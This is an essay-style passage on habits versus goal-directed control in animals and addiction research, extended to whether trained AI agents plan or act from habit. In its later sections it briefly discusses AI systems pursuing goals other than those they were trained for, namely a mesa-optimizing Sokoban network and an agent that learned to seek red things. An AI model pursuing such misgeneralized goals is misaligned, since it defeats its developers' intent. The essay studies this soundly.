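Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern with thirst. They divided 28 rats into four groups and trained them to press for a sweet or starchy drink while water was freely available. Half the rats had drunk it when thirsty and half when not. At the test, when pressing produced no drink, only the thirsty rats that had drunk it when thirsty before pressed more than the rest. Thirsty rats without that experience also wanted the drink, because they worked as hard for it as the others once pressing produced it again.

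General excitement can't explain this. In a further experiment, each rat learned to press one lever for a drink it had tasted when thirsty and another lever for a different drink it had tasted when not thirsty. When the rats were thirsty and could choose between the levers, they favoured the one for the drink they had tasted when thirsty.

Illness can also leave a rat with an outdated value for sugar. Balleine and colleagues describe a series of experiments, begun by Balleine and Dickinson in 1991, in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then became sick. The rats pressed less only after tasting the sugar again. If they had learned that sugar signals sickness, they should have pressed less straight away. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the sickness had changed how the sugar would taste, but that the rats could not know this until they tried it.

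Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest instead that the rat already knows the sugar's value, and the second taste only makes it more certain. If so, the fault lies in the choice between controllers. On either account, once the rat has tasted the sugar, it has the information it needs to stop pressing.

Long training can make an outdated value harder to correct. Dickinson and colleagues found that after extended training, rats kept pressing even if they had already eaten the pellets while full, which would normally be a sign of habit. But in a second experiment, the effect depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not on how much they had practised pressing. In a third, heavily trained rats pressed less after more experience of eating the pellets while full. At least some of the persistence that researchers have attributed to overtrained habits may therefore be goal-directed, with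 the animal needing more evidence to revise a well-established value.

### Rescorla's result

The psychologist Robert Rescorla reported experiments in 1992 and 1994 that seemed to show that rats did not need incentive learning. Balleine and colleagues describe how hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The rats then became ill once after eating one of the foods. They cut back on the action that had produced that food, even though they had not tasted it again.

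Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the action was to the food. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push open a panel to reach the magazine. Sickness reduced panel-pushing at once, without the rats having to taste the food again, but left lever-pressing unchanged. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was closer to the food.

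Two experiments published in 1995 support this. In one, the experimenters removed the panel, and changes in hunger then affected lever-pressing directly. In the other, they trained rats to perform two actions in sequence to get a pellet, then let the rats eat their fill of ordinary chow. The rats immediately did less of the second action. They did less of the first only if they had already eaten the pellets while full, just as the rats in the later experiment with sugar and illness had to taste the sugar again.

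Treating the final action as partly a conditioned reaction fits the rats with a two-action sequence well. Rescorla's rats, however, reduced the action for one food and not the action for the other. A conditioned reaction could do this only if each action, or the place where the rat performed it, reminded the rat of the particular food that action produced.

### A cue that needs no second taste

Conditioned reactions can be very specific. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave rats a lever that slid into the chamber with a distinctive sound. Each time, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The lever was only a signal, and pressing it did nothing. The rats hated the solution and turned away when the lever appeared, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.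 A lever on that wall signalled sugar solution, and they approached and nibbled it. A third lever signalled nothing.

After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its solution, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, they presented the salt lever without the salt solution. The first time it appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, even though the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

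When the experimenters delivered the salty water later that day, the rats' faces showed that they now liked it. A few days later, their salt levels were back to normal and they had mostly lost their attraction to the lever, though they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

A cached value can't do this, because every experience the rats had with the lever was bad. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the value of a cue at the moment it appears is

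$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the value the rat learned, $\kappa$ reflects its current bodily state, and the last term covers what it expects later. In a normal state $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value does not change. If the learned value is $-2$ and a lack of salt raises $\kappa$ to 100, the cue is worth about $-2 + 4.6 = 2.6$, ignoring later events, so the rat approaches it.

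The equation doesn't specify which cues $\kappa$ applies to. If the same $\kappa$ applied to every cue, the third lever would become attractive too. It has to apply only to cues for salt, so the lever must remind the rat of the salty taste and not merely of something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and argue that the rats kept a sensory memory of saltiness and that the brain gave this memory a new value when the lever appeared.

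This contrasts with incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt did not increase actions that had produced it until they had tasted it in that state. But they cite a report that rats did press more on a lever paired with salt, which they explain by saying that the lever was also a cue. If they are right, a rat can use information about an outcome's new value when approaching a cue, while its goal-directed actions still depend on the old value. However, the evidence comes from different experiments, and salt hunger may be unusual because wild animals often run short of salt and may have evolved a special response to it.

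The rats were gnawing a metal lever that gave them nothing, so approaching the cue isn't a more intelligent form of goal-directed control either. Robinson and Berridge think something similar happens in addiction, where a changed brain state could make a drug cue intensely attractive even to someone who knows the drug will be unpleasant.

### Addiction as a habit

People with an addiction keep taking a drug despite the harm it does them. This could be a habit that no longer depends on what the drug is worth to them, or a goal-directed choice by someone who values the drug too highly.

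Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed the best-known habit theory of addiction in 2005. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) describes its three stages. People first take the drug for its effects. With repetition, places and objects associated with the drug come to trigger drug-seeking directly, as a habit. Finally, the habit becomes a compulsion that even direct experience of bad results can't weaken. The theory holds that control in the brain moves from the ventral striatum to the dorsal striatum, which includes the dorsolateral region that rats need for habits.

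Hogarth describes four experiments that provide the best behavioural evidence for the habit stage. Rats learned one response for a drug and another for food, in separate sessions. When the experimenters devalued the food, the rats worked less for it in extinction, but when they devalued the drug, the rats worked for it as much as before.

Outside the laboratory, however, getting drugs can take a lot of planning. A person may have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price, in circumstances that change from day to day. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) objected in *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* that in most animal studies rats repeat a single response, which tends to produce habits whether or not addiction involves them.

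Researchers gave rats a new puzzle every day for four weeks. In one puzzle, a rat had to press a lever four times and then turn a wheel twice. Pressing five times, or poking its nose into a hole instead of turning the wheel, sent it back to the start. Solving the puzzle gave it five minutes with another lever that delivered cocaine. The rats improved during each day but never got beyond about 45% correct.

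The rats still developed signs of addiction. They took more cocaine as the weeks went by, put more effort into getting it, and readily started pressing again when a light associated with cocaine returned. Five of the 15 rats that completed the tests met at least two of three criteria for addiction-like behaviour. These five were no more motivated than the others before the puzzles, but by the end they tolerated stronger shocks to get cocaine.

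The brain results also went against the habit theory, because control did not seem to have moved to the dorsolateral striatum, the region associated with habits. A low dose of a dopamine-blocking drug there increased the rats' efforts at the puzzles, and a higher dose had no effect. The same drug reduced their efforts when given in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

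But Singer and colleagues never devalued the cocaine. They tested devaluation only in 12 other rats that had solved similar puzzles for food, and these rats worked less after eating their fill. In the cocaine experiment, the next response after 10 or 15 minutes of failure counted as a solution, so a rat could get cocaine by persisting without understanding the puzzle. And once the cocaine lever appeared, pressing it could have been a habit. The experiment makes it unlikely that addiction requires a fixed routine for seeking a drug, but habits might still matter in taking it.

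### Addiction as a choice

Hogarth argues that people with an addiction mainly make goal-directed choices but value the drug too highly, especially when they feel bad. Withdrawal, anxiety or low mood raises the drug's expected value because they have learned that it relieves these states, and for a while this outweighs their wish to stop. The choice follows from what they expect and want at that moment, even if they regret it later.

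In one study, smokers chose between earning points for tobacco and points for food. They then smoked until they no longer wanted to, and the experimenters put some in a good mood and others in a bad one. When they chose again without seeing the results, those in a good mood chose tobacco less often, as goal-directed control predicts, while those whose mood had worsened chose it more often than before. Health warnings also reduced tobacco choices in similar tests.

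Hogarth also counted how often tests of habit supported the habit theory. Only 3 of 11 devaluation tests in people who used drugs supported it, and in all three the people who adjusted poorly also understood the task less well. The two-step task supported the theory in 4 of 9 comparisons. Practice rarely produces habits in healthy people in the laboratory either, so these negative results may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the nature of addiction.

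A different objection to the rat experiments is that their conditions don't match those of human drug use. Drug habits appear mostly in rats that have only one lever at a time, and they disappear once responding produces the devalued drug again. Outside the laboratory, people have many alternatives and usually get the drug when they seek it, so such habits are unlikely to keep anyone addicted for years.

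Only indirect evidence supports Hogarth's claim that stress makes animals seek drugs by raising the drug's expected value. In people, how much a bad mood increases the desire to drink is often unrelated to the severity of alcohol dependence. It is more closely tied to psychiatric symptoms and to drinking to cope, so the theory may describe some people with an addiction much better than others.

Neither theory covers the attraction of drug cues that Robinson and Berridge describe. Singer and colleagues think this kind of "wanting" explains their results best, because the rats became willing to work harder for cocaine but didn't take more of it when getting it took almost no effort. Hogarth replies that how strongly people respond to drug cues doesn't reliably match how severe their dependence is.

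### When does new information help?

The failures differ in what kind of information changes the behaviour. The table shows what the animals or people learned after the value of an outcome had changed, or while they were being punished, and whether their behaviour changed in response.

| Behaviour | New information | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual responding for a devalued food or drug | The response produces the devalued reward again | Responding falls | Hogarth |
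| Pressing for pellets when no longer hungry | The rat eats pellets while full | Pressing falls in the next test, without pellets | Dickinson and colleagues |
| The same, after long training | The rat eats pellets while full | No change at first, but pressing falls after more such experience | Dickinson and colleagues |
| Avoiding the salt lever | None beyond the body's need for salt | Approach at first sight | Robinson and Berridge |
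| Pressing for worthless fruits, in OCD | Patients learn which fruits are worthless | More slips than in healthy people | *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* |
| Taking cocaine despite shocks, after 100 days of use | A shock for responding | About 20% of rats continue | *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* |

A rat that has an outdated value for an outcome can change any action that leads to it after experiencing the outcome alone, but to change a habit, a rat has to perform the action and experience the bad result, usually many times.

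Compulsions in OCD are hard to explain as habits of this kind, because patients have had many chances to learn that their rituals are useless. One answer is that the rituals are rewarding because they relieve anxiety for a while. Another is Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory that repeating an action strengthens the habit whatever the result.

The rats that accept shocks for cocaine are the clearest case of behaviour that continues despite new information. Rats with only 40 days of cocaine use did not persist like this. In a related procedure, where seeking cocaine led to a shock half the time, every rat with a short history of cocaine use stopped seeking it. Everitt and Robbins's theory treats persistence under punishment as compulsion. But a rat might take the shock into account and still continue if it wants cocaine enough.

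Hogarth found 15 studies that measured both persistence under shock and the value of the drug to the animal. In 11 of them, the more persistent animals also valued the drug more. This supports the idea that animals persist because they value the drug too much, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of these studies inferred value from how hard an animal would work for the drug or how long it kept trying without getting any, and a strong habit could increase both.

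A better test is to devalue the cocaine itself, which can be done by giving rats their fill of it. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* draws on this method and reports that resistance to punishment was associated with habits that persisted when goal-directed control should have taken over. This supports the habit theory on the measure that its critics had found inadequate, but an association doesn't show that the habits caused the resistance.

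Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, argued that compulsion as animal researchers define it falls short of what clinicians see in patients. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replied that they had stressed the differences between addiction and OCD and neglected what the two have in common. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues defended their criticism the following year in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. Both sides accept that people with an addiction have drug habits, but they still disagree about whether those habits explain why people can't stop.

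## Does the division apply to artificial agents?

The terms model-free and model-based can describe how developers train an agent or how the trained agent chooses its actions. In the simulated rats of Daw, Niv and Dayan, a rat that learned without a world model also chose without one, because it had only stored values to act on. Developers now mostly train neural networks, which are made of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Model-free training adjusts the weights using rewards, without giving the network a world model or a procedure for searching one. But the trained network can carry out many kinds of computation that earn reward, and these could include planning. So model-free training doesn't establish that an agent acts from habit.

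### Learning with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. Each network received its last action and reward as inputs. In the simplest experiment, a network of 48 units chose 100 times between two options with unknown chances of reward, then started again with a new pair. After 20,000 of these rounds, the experimenters froze the weights, but the network could still learn which option in a new pair was better. This learning had to take place in the network's activity, through a second learning procedure that model-free training had produced.

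The two learning procedures can be very different. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) used a learning rate of 0.00005 to adjust a network's weights. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted to new results at a rate thousands of times higher. Like people, it adjusted faster when the chances of reward kept changing.

They also gave a network the two-step task, in which the first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other. With its weights frozen, the network switched its first choice when a reward followed a rare transition, as a planner would. Its reward prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

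Akam and colleagues had already shown that elaborate habits can produce this pattern of choices, and the 2016 paper acknowledges the problem. In 2018 Wang and colleagues looked at the influence of several earlier trials and ruled out one model-free explanation. But Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and compared their choices with four families of strategy. Trial by trial, the choices were consistent with a strategy that infers which place is currently the good one, not with model-based planning, and the match became closer with more training.

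One of the habits that Akam and colleagues simulated worked this way, without looking ahead. In the 2016 experiment, each choice's usual destination never changed, so the network did not need to predict it afresh. The two-step results therefore show that model-free training can produce quick, sensible adjustment, but they are weak evidence that it can produce planning.

Training may also produce the division between habit and planning. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a system in which a clean separation between model-based and model-free learning can arise even though no one designed it in. Disabling one of the system's networks made its choices on the two-step task less model-based, much as disrupting the prefrontal cortex does in people.

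### Planning in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels.

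Guez and colleagues judged planning by what the network could do. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. Their network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When they gave it extra thinking time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A stored response to the opening position would presumably not improve with the extra steps.

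*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tracked the benefit of extra time through training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. Perhaps a practised network can solve a medium level without the extra time. The growing benefit on hard levels differs from the effect of practice on overtrained rats, whose behaviour becomes less sensitive to its consequences.

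Extra thinking time could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find plans, they used linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a fact from a network's activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone, so the network had computed a good deal about its own future moves.

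Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network started with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues gave it five extra steps before its first move, the routes predicted its subsequent actions more accurately.

They then altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added patterns from the probes to the network's activity to mark the short way as unused and point the agent toward the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of similar strength, it took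 the long path in 28% to 34% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 4% to 32%. This is the kind of evidence that Heyes and Dickinson ask for in animals, because it shows that the plan affects the action and doesn't merely accompany it.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from individual examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could evaluate plans. They found that 59 of the 96 channels they examined, each a grid of activity covering the board, held the plan. In one of these channels, for example, high activity on a square means that a box there will move right. When they erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

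The network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. To do this, they must encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it so another can replace it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues understood this mechanism well enough to extend it. They strengthened the relevant weights by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

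They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It searches among routes, and its standard for choosing one differs slightly from the standard used in training. Training penalised every step, but the activity in these channels doesn't measure a route's length. The network tends to select short routes because they join up sooner.

This planner might still fail a devaluation test. Routes start from a target because the weights respond to the target's appearance, and nothing in the mechanism found so far represents the current value of putting a box there. If the designers made one target worthless without changing how it looked, the network would presumably keep planning routes to it until more training changed its weights, even though it is flexible about which route to take. This is a guess, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't identify what 21 of the channels do.

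Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and another game. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### A theorem about world models

The Sokoban network has one kind of goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of longer goals must have learned a world model, however its developers trained it.

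In their setting, the agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on the goal and on what has happened so far. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. The number of sub-goals in the longest series is the goal's depth, and $n$ is the greatest depth the agent can handle. The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$,

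$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a particular next situation. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate $p$ from the agent's choices alone. If the estimate is $q$ and $n$ is at least 2, the error is limited by

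$$|q - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives the largest possible error when the true probability is 0.5.

| Greatest depth of goal, $n$ | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless here, since any guess between 0 and 1 would be within 0.5 of the truth. But at a depth of 1,001, even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have a fairly accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in 1,000 times, the limit for an agent with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about how likely that event is.

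The procedure offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. In a simplified example, a lever works 30% of the time and the agent will pull it 100 times. We ask the agent to bet on whether the lever will work at most 10 times or more than 10 times, then repeat the question with 11, 12 and so on. A good agent changes its bet at about 30, so we can infer the probability without looking inside the agent.

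The proof assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can fully observe each one and reach it from any other, and that the rules never change. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

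Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. If we had a complete record of where an experienced taxi driver turns for every destination, we could reconstruct much of the street map, whether the driver had worked out each route or memorised it. Similarly, an enormous table of the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. We could recover the model from the table, but looking up an entry involves no comparison of possible futures.

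They also say the result rules out a model-free path to general agents, but this applies only to what the finished agent contains. Model-free training could still produce a general agent, provided the network learned a world model along the way, as the Sokoban network partly did. The theorem does not imply that an agent needs a world model if it only ever has to pull one lever, or if it aims only at the immediate result of its next action.

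The theorem covers only half of what goal-directed control means in animals. It concerns what an agent must have learned about the consequences of its actions. The goals come from outside the agent, so the theorem doesn't show whether an agent would stop pursuing an outcome that had lost its value.

### Two ways of comparing brains with machines

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, treats the brain as a model-based learner. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent with a world model and a separate, learned estimate of how desirable each possible plan is. Reward trains this estimate. The agent then plans how to get what it has come to desire, which need not be reward itself.

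In Byrnes's example, a child eats candy, finds it rewarding and comes to want it. Years later, the same person learns that candy produces certain signals in the brain. They don't come to want the signals, because they already expect the reward from candy, so no prediction error remains to create a new desire. A machine built this way could likewise have as its goal something that came with reward in training, and keep planning for it even when it no longer brought reward.

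In Byrnes's account, the cortex predicts what a plan will lead to, and older parts of the brain value that outcome according to the body's current needs, so a plan to eat is more desirable when the animal is hungry than when it is full. This fits Robinson and Berridge's rats, which approached the salt lever as soon as they lacked salt. It fits incentive learning less well. If the brain automatically lowered the value of every plan that led to food when an animal wasn't hungry, the rats should have pressed less for pellets at once, without first having to eat them while full. Byrnes's account needs a further explanation of why an action can depend on an outdated value while a response to a cue doesn't.

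The competing comparison gives model-free learning a larger role. On this view, the basal ganglia strengthen whatever has brought reward, so the brain builds up a collection of successful behaviours that don't have to serve any single goal. The cortex separately learns a world model by predicting sensory input. The prefrontal cortex then learns, also through reward, to plan with that model. Planning is slow because the brain is poor at long chains of steps, so people mostly rely on what has worked before.

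This borrows from the 2018 theory of Wang and colleagues, who propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own. It is much more speculative than their simulations, and the animal evidence supports it only in part. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, become more goal-directed. But in a new task, healthy rats usually start out goal-directed and form habits later, which seems to be the wrong order if planning is added to habit. That order can still fit if an adult rat learned to plan long before it entered the chamber. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory is a bigger problem. It holds that repetition alone creates habits, which would mean that habits aren't a store of past successes.

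The choice between these comparisons affects what we should expect of an AI system. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020), Byrnes contrasts a planner that training happens to produce with one that programmers write by hand and then steer with rewards as it learns. The hand-written system certainly plans, although nobody may know what goals it has learned. MuZero, a game-playing program that searches through a learned model, is close to the hand-written type. The Sokoban network is of the first type. Training may or may not produce planning in such a system, so researchers had to examine the network's activity to find out whether it planned. The second view of the brain suggests that such systems will often plan in some situations and use stored responses in others.

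### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

Writers on AI safety often compare AI training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people eat ice cream and use contraception. By analogy, an AI system selected for one goal may pursue another.

One objection to comparing AI training with evolution is that eating ice cream is an example of ordinary learning, not of a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. A person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and eats more of it, which is how reinforcement normally works. Each person learns from scratch in the modern world. Evolution supplied only the brain's learning rules and sources of reward and could not intervene during anyone's life, whereas AI developers can choose the training data and correct the rewards during training. Learning within a lifetime is therefore a better comparison for AI training, and it is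 the kind of learning the animal experiments are about.

By this argument, an AI system that acquired a bad behaviour the way people acquire a taste for ice cream would have to show that behaviour during training and be rewarded for it. Developers could then see the problem before releasing the system, at least if they recognised it as one. This doesn't help with the agent that learned to seek red things in mazes where every door was red, because its behaviour in training was exactly what its designers wanted.

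One defence of the evolution analogy is that a deployed AI system also learns in two stages. Long training sets its weights, and then it adapts to whatever it encounters, as a person adapts after inheriting a brain shaped by evolution. Wang and colleagues' networks show that this is possible. Thousands of rounds of training shaped their weights, after which the networks learned each new problem by changing only their activity, not their weights.

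Animals seem to have something like both stages within one lifetime. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment in which animals repeatedly had to learn which option was now better. Their improvement across sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while their learning within a session depended on the activity of those neurons. So having two stages isn't enough to make evolution the better comparison. For habits, the lifetime comparison is more useful, since a rat acquires its habit of pressing a lever during its own life.

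### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers usually stop changing an AI system's weights after training. A rat, by contrast, keeps learning, so its habit of pressing weakens once the presses bring disgusting pellets. An outdated value in a network's frozen weights remains however many bad results follow. The system may be able to work around it by using recent events, as Wang and colleagues' networks did, but only if it learned how to do that in training. Repetition after training also can't strengthen a habit stored in frozen weights. The overtraining effect could therefore apply to how long developers train a system, but not to how long people use it.

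AI systems also have no body whose needs change the value of an outcome. Hunger, fullness or sickness changes a food's value to a rat, but the rat may have to taste the food again before its actions reflect the change. A software agent has no equivalent of that taste unless its designers build one. It learns from an instruction, a change in its reward or an observation that an outcome has lost its value. If it then carries on as before, the reason can't be that it hasn't yet experienced the outcome in its new state. Byrnes sees this difference as an opportunity for designers to copy the way the body's needs quickly change the desirability of plans, but have a human supervisor supply the changes.

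Many current systems are language models, and people give them goals in words. Telling one that a report is no longer needed is more like telling people in the fruit task that some fruits no longer earn points than like making a rat sick. Experiments on people are therefore often a closer comparison than experiments on rats. But an instruction changes only the stated goal. Training may also have given the system tendencies that nobody stated, and withdrawing the instruction may not change them.

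Training on human text also makes the division harder to test in language models. A rat enters the chamber knowing nothing about levers, so experimenters can control what it learns about them. A language model has already learned from many descriptions of what people do, why they do it and when they stop. It may be able to explain why an action is now pointless and still perform it, as a driver who has moved house may head for the old address out of habit. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model's knowledge of an outcome controls its behaviour, and researchers need to test the behaviour as well.

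Training a language model to predict text raises the probability it gives to the word that actually came next, whether or not that word led to anything good. In this respect, it is closer to Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory of habit, in which performing an action strengthens it, than to the theory that a habit is a stored value that rises with reward. However, the model learns from what people wrote, not from its own past actions. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, so a response that looks like a habit could come from frequent repetition in the text, from reward, or from both.

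## How could an AI system be tested for habits?

An outcome devaluation test for a machine needs no lever and no lithium chloride, only an agent whose rewards the experimenters control. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, have designed one. They want to know whether a machine could help psychiatrists choose between explanations of obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the same design would show whether an AI agent acts from habit. They have not run it, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a devaluation test of a language model. (*Habit* also has a looser meaning in AI research. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares the working styles of 18 models on everyday tasks, such as how they look for information, and doesn't test whether they respond to an outcome's value.)

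### Two copies and a worthless reward

The experimenters take two copies of an agent and reward both for giving certain responses to certain cues. They train one copy briefly and the other at length, and then make one of the rewards worthless. They present the cues again without feedback, as in an extinction test, and see whether each copy still gives the response that used to earn the worthless reward.

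Schulz and Scheuber allow two ways of devaluing the outcome. The experimenters can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, as in the fruit task, or they can set its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. The silent method is closer to what happens to a rat, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent in a text game gets copper tokens by opening red doors and silver tokens by opening blue ones, and exchanges both for reward in a shop. If the experimenters stop rewarding copper while the agent is still opening red doors, it learns that red doors no longer lead to reward, and even a pure habit would weaken. They should instead start the agent in the shop with copper tokens, just as rats get their pellets with the lever absent. In the test, the agent can open doors again but cannot use the shop. To prefer blue doors, it has to combine two facts it learned separately,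 that red doors give copper and that copper is now worthless.

The experimenters would also need to check that the devaluation worked, for example by seeing whether the agent still exchanges copper when it is in the shop. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend turning rewards into losses when testing people, and checking each person individually because a group average can hide those who misunderstood. For an agent, this suggests attaching a penalty to copper and checking every training run.

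This check matters most for the copy with long training. Long training can make networks worse at learning anything new, so that copy might keep opening red doors because it never learned that copper had lost its value. Schulz and Scheuber would look for this side effect by training another copy for the same number of steps on neutral material.

AI agents also have advantages over rats as test subjects. Experimenters can devalue the outcome for one of two identical copies of a trained agent, so that the copies differ only in that respect. They can freeze the weights during the test, whereas a rat keeps learning during an extinction test. They can also start a new conversation, which removes anything stored only in the previous conversation's text but should leave a habit stored in the weights intact.

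Schulz paired identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment suggests that researchers can give two copies of a language model different reward histories and measure a lasting effect, though it didn't test for habits.

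### Weak goals or strong habits?

An agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome could have weak goal-directed control or an unusually strong habit. Researchers studying people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have struggled to tell these explanations apart. Schulz and Scheuber derive three predictions from each explanation.

| Question | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
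| When does the agent keep responding for the worthless outcome? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Yes |
| Does silencing the pathway from cue to response make it sensitive to the outcome's value? | No | Yes |

Silencing a pathway in an AI agent is analogous to damaging the dorsolateral striatum in habitual rats, which made them sensitive to devaluation. If silencing the pathway has the same effect on the agent, the agent already had the relevant knowledge and the habit was overriding it. An agent that is insensitive from the start because it never learned what red doors produce has no habit in this sense.

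The design can't show what mechanism underlies habits. Schulz and Scheuber leave out Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory, in which repetition alone builds habits, because it makes the same predictions here as the excess-habit account.

Silencing also requires researchers to distinguish the parts of an agent that produce habits from the parts that produce goal-directed control. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely allow this. The Sokoban network is a partial exception, since researchers found the channels that hold its plans. But erasing those channels would remove the planning and leave any habits in place.

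### An agent that has read about habits

Unlike a rat, a language model has probably been trained on descriptions of overtrained rats, people who drive to their old address, and psychology experiments on habit. If it keeps opening red doors in a devaluation test after long training, it may only be continuing the story in the way such stories usually go, rather than acting out of habit.

Schulz and Scheuber demonstrate the problem with an earlier study of anxiety. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and as less anxious after it then read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber described the procedure to three models from other developers and asked what a person would score. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original result could therefore come from a model in an anxious state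 or from one that gives the answers its training text makes likely.

A forecast like this suits experiments in which a text causes the change, because another model can read the same text. In the devaluation experiment, rewards change the agent's weights instead. For such cases, Schulz and Scheuber's main control is a "told copy", which is the same model before training, given a written description of the training history. It might read that it has opened thousands of red doors, received copper each time and exchanged the copper for reward. The experimenters then devalue copper and test this copy like the others.

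If the told copy also keeps opening red doors, the description alone is enough to produce the pattern, and the experiment gives no evidence of a habit. If only the trained copy keeps opening them, training has added something that the description didn't. But the experimenters first have to show, on a separate task, that the told copy can use such a description, since a small model might behave differently just because it can't follow a long account of its own past.

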